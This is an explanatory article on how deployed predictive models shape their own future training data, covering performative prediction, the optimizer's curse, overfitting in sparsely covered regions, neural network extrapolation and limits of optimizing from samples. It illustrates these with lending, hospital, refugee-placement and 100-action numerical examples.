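# Overfitting in low-density regions when a deployed model shapes its future training data

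## How does a deployed model shape the data it is later trained on?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to past examples to predict the outcomes of new ones. The standard theory assumes that old and new examples come from one fixed source, and that the model's predictions don't affect it. Many deployed models do affect it. For example, a credit score affects who gets a loan and at what price, and the record of that loan later goes into the training set for the next scoring model.

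Such a loop can go wrong when a model overfits in low-density regions. The model makes large errors on kinds of cases that are rare in its training data, people act on those predictions, and their actions help determine which data come next. The new data may reveal the errors or leave them uncorrected.

The worry that a prediction can change what it predicts is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast varies.

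### The retraining cycle

Suppose a lender has records of past loans, each listing the borrower's features, such as income and payment history, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender fits a model that estimates the chance of repayment and chooses a cut-off score for approving loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The lender publishes the model, and the population responds to it. The lender then sees new applicants' features, computes their scores and accepts those at or above the cut-off. It learns who repaid only among the applicants it accepted. It then fits a new model to the data it has collected, and the cycle repeats.

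The *data distribution* describes roughly how often each combination of features and outcome occurs in the process that produced the lender's existing training data. Its *density* at a point measures how much probability lies near that point. A *low-density region* is a part of the space of possible cases with so little probability that it contains few or no training examples.

A *policy* is any rule that picks actions, designs, answers or decisions. A predictor becomes a policy once somebody acts on its outputs, so the lender's model and its cut-off together form a policy. The *data-collecting policy* is the rule that was in force when the existing data were collected, such as the judgment of loan officers, and the *deployed policy* is the new rule that replaces it. *Coverage* is how much probability the data distribution puts on the cases a policy would produce. If the officers almost never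 lent to self-employed people under 25 and the new rule would lend to many of them, coverage of that group is poor.

The lender's repayment model is also a *scoring model*, a learned model that someone uses to judge options before deployment. In other settings, the scoring model might be a reward model that grades a chatbot's answers or a learned simulator of a robot's surroundings. Many scoring models are *flexible models*, meaning they can fit their training points closely, but the data barely constrain their values between and beyond those points. Suppose the files contain four self-employed borrowers under 25, and all four repaid. A flexible model can put the group's default risk close to zero. But if the true rate were 20%, all four would still repay about 41% of the time.

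### How deployment changes the data

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted feedback loops into five types, according to which part of the process a decision feeds back into. Three broader types are enough here: people respond to the model, deployment changes which inputs occur, or deployment determines which outcomes anyone sees.

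Lending is the usual example of how people's responses to a prediction can change the outcome. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may still grant the loan but at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A response can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon return after discharge, and a high score triggers follow-up care that can prevent the return. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Retraining on the resulting records makes the readmission model underestimate the risk for patients who get no extra care, and makes the mortality model more confident in a prediction that it helped to fulfil.

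Deployment can change which inputs occur without changing anyone's outcome. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition products that work less well for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the products, so later training data come mostly from native speakers, and the model gets even worse for the people who left. The model's errors have helped make their accents a low-density region. Language models can do this too, because the output of one model can end up in the training set of a later one, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note.

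The lender's missing repayment records belong to the remaining kind, where the decision determines which outcomes are recorded. Pagan and colleagues observe that a hiring algorithm gathers evidence only about the candidates the firm hired, and that a predictive policing system records crime only in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol. Outcomes that appear only for accepted cases are called *selective labels*.

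A new credit model may at once change applicants' behaviour, attract a different mix of applicants and hide the outcomes of those it turns away. Fybish and Susnjak separate shifts that a model causes from those with outside causes, such as an ageing population. They also distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, as when a triage system alters which patients turn up at a hospital. Under *concept shift*, the relation itself changes, as when follow-up care lowers the readmission risk of patients whose recorded features are unchanged.

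### Overfitting, misspecification and real change

Suppose the lender's model predicts that 2% of young self-employed applicants will default, but after deployment 25% of them do. Three different faults could cause that gap.

*Overfitting* means fitting noise as though it were signal. The four early borrowers happened to repay, so the model overestimates how likely the rest of the group is to repay. More records of the same kind, gathered under the same conditions, would correct the estimate.

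*Misspecification* means that no setting of the model's parameters can express the true relation. For example, if default is common at both very low and very high incomes, a model in which risk can only fall as income rises will be wrong somewhere, however much data it is trained on. More data only brings the fit closer to the best curve the model can express, and which curve is best depends on where the data lie. A misspecified model can therefore fit the old applicants tolerably and a new mix of applicants badly.

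With a *real change*, the old estimate may have been correct when the lender made it. For example, the new policy might charge these applicants a higher rate, which pushes some of them into default. The lender could not have learned this from records at the old rate, however many it had.

Which of these faults occurs depends partly on the model's inputs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the lender could predict default conditional on the interest rate. The model then learns the effect of the rate, which no longer looks like a change in the world. But the lender now needs records of similar people at different rates. Where it has none, the problem of real change has become a problem of coverage, and a flexible model's predictions will be guesses.

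The three faults look alike in a single disappointing result, but they need different remedies. A lender that mistakes overfitting for a change in applicants' behaviour may discard old data that it badly needs.

### Performative prediction

The standard mathematical treatment is *Performative Prediction*, which dates from 2020 (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). In that paper, a prediction is *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. The *distribution map* D sends each θ to D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

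Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. The *decoupled risk* DPR(φ, θ) is the expected loss of model θ on data from D(φ), the distribution that arises when a different model φ is in use. The *performative risk* is the case where both models are the same:

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ).

A lender that tests a candidate model θ on records gathered under its current model φ is estimating DPR(φ, θ). What it will experience after the switch is PR(θ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the relation as an identity:

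PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

They call reducing the first term *learning*, which means predicting better under present conditions, and reducing the bracketed term *steering*, which means moving the world to a distribution where prediction is easier. Data from the current deployment give direct information about the first term only.

These definitions give two notions of a good model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the distribution it induces, so retraining on data from that distribution returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the incoming data give no reason to switch, although another model might do better once deployed.

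Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the prediction, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the coin. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX and is scored by squared error. If ε = 0, the best choice is θ = μ. With influence, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

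When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25. If X = +1, it predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 0.333 and predicts an 83% chance, but heads comes up only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated prediction pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty, which makes the coin easier to predict. Because of this steering, a low performative risk does not by itself mean that a model describes the world accurately.

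### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of the lender's cycle *repeated risk minimization*. In each round, one deploys the current model θₜ, observes the resulting distribution D(θₜ), and chooses as θₜ₊₁ the model with the lowest expected loss on that distribution. In the coin example, this turns 0.2 into 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, approaching the stable value of 0.25.

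Their central theorem guarantees convergence to a single stable model whenever

εβ/γ < 1.

ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the distributions they induce differ by at most εd. This difference is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. β measures the smoothness of the loss. When a data point moves by some distance, the training gradient changes by at most β times that distance. γ measures the curvature of the loss in the parameters, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. A loss whose curvature is always at least some positive γ is *strongly convex*.

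The condition comes from tracing how a change in the deployed parameters affects the retrained ones. If the deployed parameters change by d, the data shift by at most εd, and the gradient changes by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβd/γ. If that is less than d, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. At a factor of one half, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold.

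Without these assumptions, retraining can cycle forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever that number is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes the model alternate between 0 and 1, and it is wrong every time, while a constant prediction of ½ would have done better. When the assumptions hold, the stable model is also within a distance of 2Lε/γ of the optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves.

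*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) loosens the condition by letting a share α of the data come from a source that the model does not affect. The factor becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, so if half the data come from this source, retraining can tolerate a response twice as strong. However, the outside source may drift, in which case the stable point moves and retraining lags behind it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong model influence using the example of a video platform that predicts watch time and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. Suppose a video's average watch time is a fixed multiple of its underlying quality plus b times its predicted watch time. Retraining without a penalty diverges once b exceeds 1. Hardt proves that a penalty of size δ on large predictions restores convergence whenever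 the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ, so b = 3 requires a penalty above 2. The predictions then converge to a multiple of quality, which ranks the videos correctly, but true watch times are 1 + δ times the predicted ones.

### Whole distributions and finite samples

All of these convergence results assume that each round of training uses the entire distribution D(θₜ), so they don't account for the error that comes from having few examples of some kind of case. Hardt's proof, for example, allows deployment to reweight the population of videos in any way, so long as no kind of video goes from possible to impossible or back. When training uses the whole distribution, even a kind of video that makes up one view in a million contributes its correct average watch time, and the best prediction for it is the same as if it were common. But a sample of 10,000 views has only about a 1% chance of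 including even one such video.

Perdomo and colleagues have a separate result for finite samples. It requires a stronger condition, ε < γ/(2β), and fresh data at every round. The amount of data per round grows in proportion to (1/(εδ))ᵐ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where δ is how close to the stable point one wants to get and m is the number of dimensions of a data point. If εδ is 0.1, each additional feature multiplies the sample size in the guarantee by ten. This amount suffices in the worst case, and real problems may need far less, but with dozens of features it is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

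In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what one can learn about a population from a sample when either may react to the model. They note that earlier work mainly studied the stability and optimality of models on whole populations. For example, a navigation company might try out a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the trial drivers react in ways that confirm the predictions, while the wider population reacts in ways that defeat them. Rodemann and colleagues prove bounds on this error that depend on the size of the sample and the share of its members who changed their behaviour. When applied to German employment records, the bound loosens as the job centre assigns more people to training based on its predictions. The more an institution changes a population, the less reliably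 it can learn about it. However, these bounds apply to average loss, and a model can have a low average loss while being badly wrong in a region that few cases reach.

There is also less evidence for the theory than the number of papers suggests. In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues find that most of the literature focuses on convergence guarantees and that few studies include real-world experiments. Researchers usually take a fixed dataset, such as old credit records, and add an invented rule for how people react to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a distribution map from actual deployments. This is partly because borrowers may take years to adjust their finances to a new scoring rule, and partly because an institution observes D(θ) only for the models it has deployed.

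A fixed model gives each applicant one score, so even a long and careful record of one deployment never shows the lender how a person with the same features would have behaved under a different score. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe such data as lacking coverage. A model fitted to the data can reproduce what happened under the old predictions without having learned how a different prediction would affect the outcome.

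## Why does a flexible model report improvement where it has little data?

The option with the highest predicted value tends to be one that the model has overestimated. A flexible model makes its largest errors where it has the least data, so a policy chosen for its high predicted value moves towards low-density regions, and the model predicts that the move is an improvement. This can happen even if every prediction is right on average and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

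The errors grow because of sampling noise. If outcomes vary around an option's true value with standard deviation σ, the average of n observations has a standard error of σ/√n. With a hundredth of the data, the standard error is ten times as large. A flexible model estimates each kind of case mainly from similar cases, so n is roughly the number of similar cases, not the size of the whole dataset. A lender with a million records, but only four from self-employed people under 25, has an n of about four for that group.

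### The optimizer's curse

Noise alone would make the model's estimates too high for some options and too low for others. The bias comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate, which favors overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who always choose this way should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average.

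Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V* be the highest estimate, μ* the true value of the option that has it, and M the true value of the best option. V* is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, because V* is the highest of them all. The estimate for the truly best option averages M, so V* must average at least M. The chosen option's true value can never exceed M. Writing E for an average over the possible errors,

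E[V*] ≥ M ≥ E[μ*].

*Valuing Winners* (2026) measures the resulting error both as the gap between the winning estimate and M, the true value of the best option, and as the gap between that estimate and μ*, the true value of the chosen option. Someone who deploys the winner experiences the second gap, which is at least as large on average because the chosen option is sometimes not the best one.

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options of equal true value, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With ten options, it is 1.54 too high. The bias shrinks slowly as the true values move apart. When three true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the highest estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, according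 to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original figures.

Errors shared by all the options do less harm. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing one oil field, which may all use the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others.

Auctions have a similar problem, called the *winner's curse*, because the highest bid tends to come from a bidder who has overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

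*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) points out that the curse is also closely related to overfitting. Training selects the parameters with the lowest loss on the training data, so the training loss is usually lower than the loss on new data. Choosing a policy by its predicted value then adds a second round of selection.

### An example with 100 actions

Suppose a policy can take any of 100 actions, each with a true value of 0. Each observed outcome is the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The policy that collected the data took 90 of the actions 100 times each and the other ten once each. The scoring model is as flexible as possible, so it scores each action by the average of that action's observed outcomes.

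| | Well-covered actions | Sparse actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 90 | 10 |
| Observations per action | 100 | 1 |
| Share of all 9,010 observations | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Standard error of each score | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average of the highest score | 0.25 | 1.54 |
| Chance that the overall winner is in this group | under 1% | over 99% |

The highest of 90 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so with a standard error of 0.1, the highest score among the well-covered actions averages about 0.25. The ten sparse actions have a standard error of 1, so their highest score averages 1.54, as in Smith and Winkler's case. A well-covered action can score highest only if all ten sparse scores fall below roughly 0.25. Each has a probability of about 0.6 of doing so, so the probability that all ten do is about 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.006.

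The old policy earned 0 on average, so the model predicts a gain of about 1.54 from switching to the winner. The true gain is 0. The switch also changes the distribution of cases, because the old policy took the winning action once in 9,010 decisions and the new policy takes it every time.

Uneven coverage, rather than a lack of data overall, causes most of the false gain. If the old policy had spread the same 9,010 observations evenly, each action would have about 90, and the highest score would average only 0.26. The false gain with uneven coverage is almost six times as large.

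The lowest of the sparse scores is just as wrong, at about −1.54 on average. But the new policy avoids that action, so the action produces no disappointing results, and nobody would find out if it were a good one. How these errors change in later rounds depends on which actions the new policy keeps taking.

The sparse actions can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a well-covered action has a true value of 0.5 and its score has a standard error of 0.1. Its score will be around 0.5, which is strong evidence that it beats the old policy. But at least one sparse action with a true value of 0 will still outscore it about 97% of the time. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows a more general problem. When some observations are noisier than others, always choosing the highest observed value can lead to an expected *regret* (how far a choice falls short of the best available)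 that is arbitrarily many times the best rule's, even if all the noise averages zero.

Errors can build up when a problem involves a sequence of actions, as real problems often do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that learn a policy from a fixed record of past actions and rewards. Many of these methods fit a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward that follows an action. If the value function is too high for some unfamiliar actions, a policy trained to maximise it will learn to take them. The value function also learns from its own estimates, because its target for one action is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next action. An overestimate at one step therefore raises the estimates for the steps before it.

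Suppose choosing the highest estimate adds a bias b at every step, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. The total overestimate then approaches γb/(1 − γ). With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 9.9, about a hundred times the bias from a single choice. If the policy could try these actions during training, the rewards would show that the estimates were too high, but a fixed dataset does not allow this.

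### Why held-out data miss the error

The usual check on a model is to compare its predictions with *held-out data*, which come from the same source as the training data but played no part in the fitting. Suppose the owner of the 100-action model collects another 9,010 observations in the same proportions as before. The expected squared error on a new observation is the variance of the noise, which is 1, plus the variance of the score. That makes 1.01 for a well-covered action and 2 for a sparse one. The average over the held-out data is

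(9,000 × 1.01 + 10 × 2) / 9,010 ≈ 1.011.

Even a perfect model would score 1, because it couldn't predict the noise. The excess above 1 is 0.011, and the ten sparse actions account for only about 0.001 of it. The result of a test this size would vary by about 0.015 from sample to sample, so the test could not reliably detect the whole excess, let alone the sparse actions' share.

After deployment, every case involves the winning action. The expected squared error is about 3.7, higher than the 2 for a typical sparse action, because the policy has picked the most overestimated of the ten. In performative prediction terms, the risk has risen from 1.011 (decoupled) to 3.7 (performative), although no action's value has changed.

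A better test would use only held-out outcomes for the winning action. Those outcomes played no part in choosing the action, so their average is an unbiased estimate of its true value. But the held-out data contain only one such outcome, so the estimate has a standard error of 1. At the rate the old policy sampled this action, the owner would need about 900,000 more observations to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

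People still often rely on overall accuracy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to choose a policy and reported how much it would improve outcomes. In 53 of them, the estimated improvement came from a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. Twenty-five of the 53 defended their estimate by citing the model's accuracy. Bastani and colleagues explain that these accuracy checks measure average performance, while optimization selects cases where the remaining errors are large and favourable. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a model can be accurate on average but inaccurate near the best solution.

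### What flexibility changes

The model in the example has 100 free parameters, one for each action. A much more rigid model would pool all 9,010 observations into a single mean and give every action that score. The mean would have a standard error of only 0.01, and the model would predict no gain from switching because all the scores would be equal. Pooling makes the error the same for every action, like the shared estimate of oil in the field. But it also hides real differences. If one well-covered action had a true value of 0.5, this model would give it the same score as the rest, although 100 observations are plenty to show that it is better.

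Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a *prior*, a judgment made beforehand about what values are plausible. Suppose the analyst expects true values to vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each well-covered score by 0.8 and each sparse score by about 0.04. The best well-covered score falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and the best sparse score from 1.54 to 0.06, so a well-covered action now almost always has the highest score. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same reversal, where choosing the highest raw estimate favours noisy options until the evaluator shrinks noisy estimates towards the mean.

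The remaining predicted gain of 0.20 is false in this example because the true values don't vary, but the analyst chose a prior in which they do. If they did vary as the analyst expected, the predicted gain would be right on average. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because someone has to supply these prior probabilities. That matters most for the sparse actions, where the prior has 96% of the weight and the single observation has 4%, so the correction depends almost entirely on how accurate the prior is.

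A rigid model can also be badly wrong in a low-density region, because its form makes it extend the pattern in well-covered cases to rare ones. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. Say the outcome rises steadily from 0 to a peak of 100 at a strength of 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strength. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all strengths, fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6. It predicts that full strength is best, with an outcome of 99.5, but the actual outcome is 0. The old policy chose strengths at random and averaged 50, so switching to full strength has a predicted gain of 49.5 but an actual loss of 50.

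Here the false improvement comes entirely from misspecification, because there is no sampling noise. A flexible model would have detected the drop easily, since 1% of an unlimited dataset is still unlimited. The best amount of flexibility therefore depends on how much data the region contains and on whether a simpler model's assumptions hold there.

*Regularization*, which penalises complicated or extreme fits, is a common way to limit a flexible model, but it doesn't reliably make the model's predictions cautious. Bastani and colleagues show this with a model for placing refugees in one of two locations, A and B. Each refugee has a single characteristic x, which averages 0, and the true expected outcome at either location is b times x, where b is positive. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the records show that x predicts outcomes there but provide little evidence about whether it does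 at A.

The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients. The penalty is smallest when the model splits the effect of x equally between a part that applies everywhere and a part that applies only at B, so the model predicts bx at B but only bx/2 at A. For refugees with a negative x, the prediction for A is closer to zero and therefore higher, so the model recommends sending them there. It predicts an average gain of about 0.2b per refugee, even though the choice of location makes no real difference.

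*Sample splitting* uses one part of the data to choose the policy and another to fit a separate model that evaluates it. This would have worked in the 100-action example, where the errors are random noise, because the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes. It does not remove the false gain in the refugee example, because both models are fitted with the same penalty to data with few refugees at A, so they make the same mistake. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can remain even when the fitted model is accurate, stable from sample to sample and of the correct form. They also ran a more realistic simulation in which no placement policy could raise employment, and models still predicted gains of around 60%.

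### Neural networks far from their data

What a neural network learns from one case affects its predictions for others, in ways that depend on its design and training. It has neither a separate parameter for every action nor a single mean for all of them. Networks that fit the training data equally well can make very different predictions far from that data.

Many networks use *ReLU* units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the network continues the linear piece at the edge of the training data indefinitely beyond it. If the predicted value is rising at the edge, a search finds higher scores the farther it goes from the data. In networks whose units level off, the predictions settle at a constant instead.

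*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves two results for infinitely wide networks, a standard idealisation. For some datasets, the average prediction of a plain ReLU network grows without limit as inputs move away from the data. The average prediction stays bounded for every dataset if the network has at least one *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread.

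Ziomek and colleagues also tested ordinary finite networks. In one experiment, they trained them to predict a structural property of proteins, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On held-out proteins of similar size, a plain network explained 58% of the variance and a network with layer normalisation throughout explained 60%. On larger proteins, the figures were 31% and 50%. Testing only on the smaller proteins would have shown almost none of this difference.

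A bounded prediction can still be a moderate overestimate, which is enough to rank first if the other scores are lower. The guarantee that predictions are bounded also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues prove that some networks with layer normalisation have other parameter settings that fit the training data just as well but give unbounded predictions.

Not all networks produce extreme values on unfamiliar inputs. Ziomek and colleagues cite experiments by Katie Kang and others in which networks with very many input dimensions tended to revert to the constant that best fits the training data. This would give unfamiliar options roughly average scores, much as a prior does. But individual inputs can depart from this tendency, and a search for the highest score favors those whose scores are too high. If the search covers millions of candidates, a few large overestimates may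 be enough to make it select a poor one.

A model's inputs can matter as much as its architecture. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two identical networks to reproduce a sine wave between −π and π. One received x as input and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% within that range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%.

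The second network did well because its inputs were designed on the assumption that the pattern repeats. Over the training range, a certain ninth-degree polynomial differs from the sine wave by less than 1.1%, but the two separate rapidly beyond that range. If the polynomial had been the true function, the second network's error outside the range would have been 99.8%. Aguilar and colleagues prove that when the noise is large compared with the difference between two such candidates, no test on data from the training range can reliably identify the correct one. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out different parts of the data, has the same limit. Observations just beyond the range can help because the candidates begin to differ there.

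Some tasks require a model to score unfamiliar inputs. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) discusses the design of proteins and materials, where the aim is often to find something better than any example measured so far. The model's scores are trustworthy only near the training data, but the search has to move away from that data to find a better design.

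## Can a model be accurate on average and still rank policies wrongly?

A model can be accurate on average and still rank policies wrongly, even when its training data contain no noise. In the 100-action example, the model chose badly because its scores for the sparse actions were noisy. In the first group of problems below, every recorded value is exact and a learned model predicts almost every new case correctly, but the data still don't show which option is best.

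### Optimization from samples

In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) asked whether data good enough to learn a function are also good enough to optimize it. In their framework, called *optimization from samples*, an unknown function f assigns a value to every subset of n elements. For example, the elements might be people a campaign could recruit, and f the number of others they would reach. An algorithm receives example subsets, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with their exact values, and must return a subset whose value is close to the best possible. The number of examples can grow only polynomially with n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). Computing time is unlimited, so if every algorithm fails, the examples must lack the necessary information.

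Under the standard definition of learning, a model only has to be accurate on most new examples from the same distribution as its training data. A class of functions is *PAC learnable* (probably approximately correct) if a polynomial number of training examples is very likely to produce such a model.

Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, give a simple case in which a model can be accurate on average and still rank options wrongly. Lower values are better. Suppose there are 10,000 elements, of which an unknown 100 are "good". If a subset is missing at least one good element, its value is ½ plus its size divided by 20,000. If it contains all 100, its value is the number of other elements divided by 20,000. The best subset therefore contains only the 100 good elements and has a value of 0.

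If each example includes each element with probability ½, the chance that it contains all 100 good ones is about one in 10³⁰, so even a billion examples would almost certainly include no such subset. A model that predicts ½ plus size/20,000 for every subset will therefore fit all the training and held-out data perfectly. Lower values are better here, and the model ranks the empty subset first, at 0.5, while giving the true best subset 0.505. Its prediction for the empty subset is correct, so later results from choosing that subset will not reveal the missed improvement.

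A cleverer algorithm would do no better, because the examples look the same for almost every possible choice of the 100 good elements. Balkanski and Singer also show that data help little in the worst case. For any function of this type with values between 0 and 1, choosing the empty subset or the full set by coin toss comes within ½ of the minimum on average, without using any data. No algorithm with polynomially many examples can guarantee an appreciably closer result.

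The difficulty disappears if one can choose which subsets to measure. In this example, it is enough to measure the full set and then the full set with each element removed in turn, which takes 10,001 measurements. Removing a good element raises the value from 0.495 to almost 1, while removing any other element lowers it slightly.

A different sampling scheme would also solve this example, because nearly full subsets reveal which elements are good. Balkanski and Singer therefore construct a second class of functions in which about half the elements are *masking elements*. A single masking element in a large subset hides the difference between good and bad elements, and almost every large subset contains one. These functions are PAC learnable under every distribution, but for any distribution of examples and any algorithm, the class contains a function on which the algorithm fails.

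### Maximum coverage and convex minimization

The main result of Balkanski and colleagues concerns the *maximum coverage* problem, where "coverage" does not refer to data coverage. Each element covers certain weighted points, and the aim is to choose at most k elements that cover as much weight as possible. If the value of any subset can be measured, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the element contributing the most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. Coverage functions are also learnable to any constant accuracy. Yet no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best value from polynomially many examples, whatever distribution they come from.

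The proof uses one good group of elements hidden among several bad ones. With a million elements, there are about 16 groups of 250, and the rest are masking elements. Members of the good group cover mostly different points, while members of a bad group overlap heavily. An example subset of 4,000 elements contains only about one member of each group, too few to show any overlap. In much larger subsets, the masking elements cover everything by themselves. An algorithm can work out which elements belong together but not which group is good, and a guess achieves about a sixteenth of the best value.

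Both the data-collecting policy and the best policy use these elements, so a count of how often each one appears in the data would show no problem. But the data lack the combination of many good elements without the masking ones.

*The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) proves that finding a useful approximation to a convex function's minimum can take a number of examples exponential in the number of dimensions, even when the function is PAC learnable. This holds even though a convex function is shaped like a bowl and has no false valleys to trap a search. For functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm given polynomially many examples can guarantee approximating the minimum with an error appreciably below ½. Qian and colleagues, who review these results, report that the number of examples needed to learn the functions in the proof grows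 only linearly with the dimension.

These are worst-case results for large problems, and some of them strengthen slowly as n grows. In a version of the coverage theorem where the number of points is polynomial in n, a million elements would give only about five groups. Many functions are also much easier to optimize from examples. If a subset's value is the sum of its elements' values, and the examples include elements independently, we can estimate each element's contribution by comparing examples with and without it. If a subset is worth only as much as its best element, Balkanski and colleagues prove that examples can identify the best choice even though they don't determine the function everywhere. Poor elements rarely affect an example's value, so their exact values may remain unknown, but the choice doesn't depend on them.

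Richer records can also help. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) studies examples that show which points each element covers, instead of only the total. This avoids the impossibility for some distributions of examples, but not all. It also helps to aim only to choose well among options sampled from the data distribution, since the impossibility concerns finding the best option anywhere. Qian and colleagues cite a result by Rosenfeld and others that essentially the same accuracy as in the coverage problem is enough for this narrower aim.

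### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

A search evaluates only some of the possible options, so a model may not need to be accurate everywhere. Qian and colleagues define *algorithm-dependent learnability* as accuracy at every point that a particular optimizer evaluates while it runs on the learned model. If the optimizer compares values, each prediction must be within a factor of 1 ± β of the true value, but if it follows slopes, the slopes must be accurate.

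They prove that this is sufficient in three settings, including the greedy method for coverage problems. Write q = (1 − β)/(1 + β). When greedy selection chooses k elements using the learned model, it achieves at least this share of the best true value:

(q/k) / [1 − q(1 − 1/k)] × {1 − [q(1 − 1/k)]ᵏ}.

| Largest error on the path (β) | Guarantee for 10 elements | Guarantee for 100 elements |
|---|---|---|
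| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

The guarantee weakens quickly because an error can divert the search at every step. The other two settings are local search, which adds or removes one element at a time, and gradient descent on a convex function. Taking more steps shrinks one part of the bound for gradient descent, but not another part, which equals the slope error times the width of the search space.

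The path includes the options that the optimizer rejects. Choosing 10 elements from 1,000 greedily means evaluating 9,955 subsets, and underestimating any one of them could make the search miss a good choice. Nobody knows the path before fitting the model, because the model determines where the search goes. After fitting, one can run the search and list every subset it evaluates, but the old data may not contain their true values. Measuring those subsets would help, but refitting the model to the new data could lead the next search to different subsets.

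The theorems therefore replace one unknown with another that is often smaller, but they don't overturn the impossibility results. In the hard coverage problems, no learning method can reliably keep the errors on the greedy path well below 1/k. If one could, greedy selection could use the examples to achieve a fixed share of the best value, which Balkanski and colleagues proved impossible.

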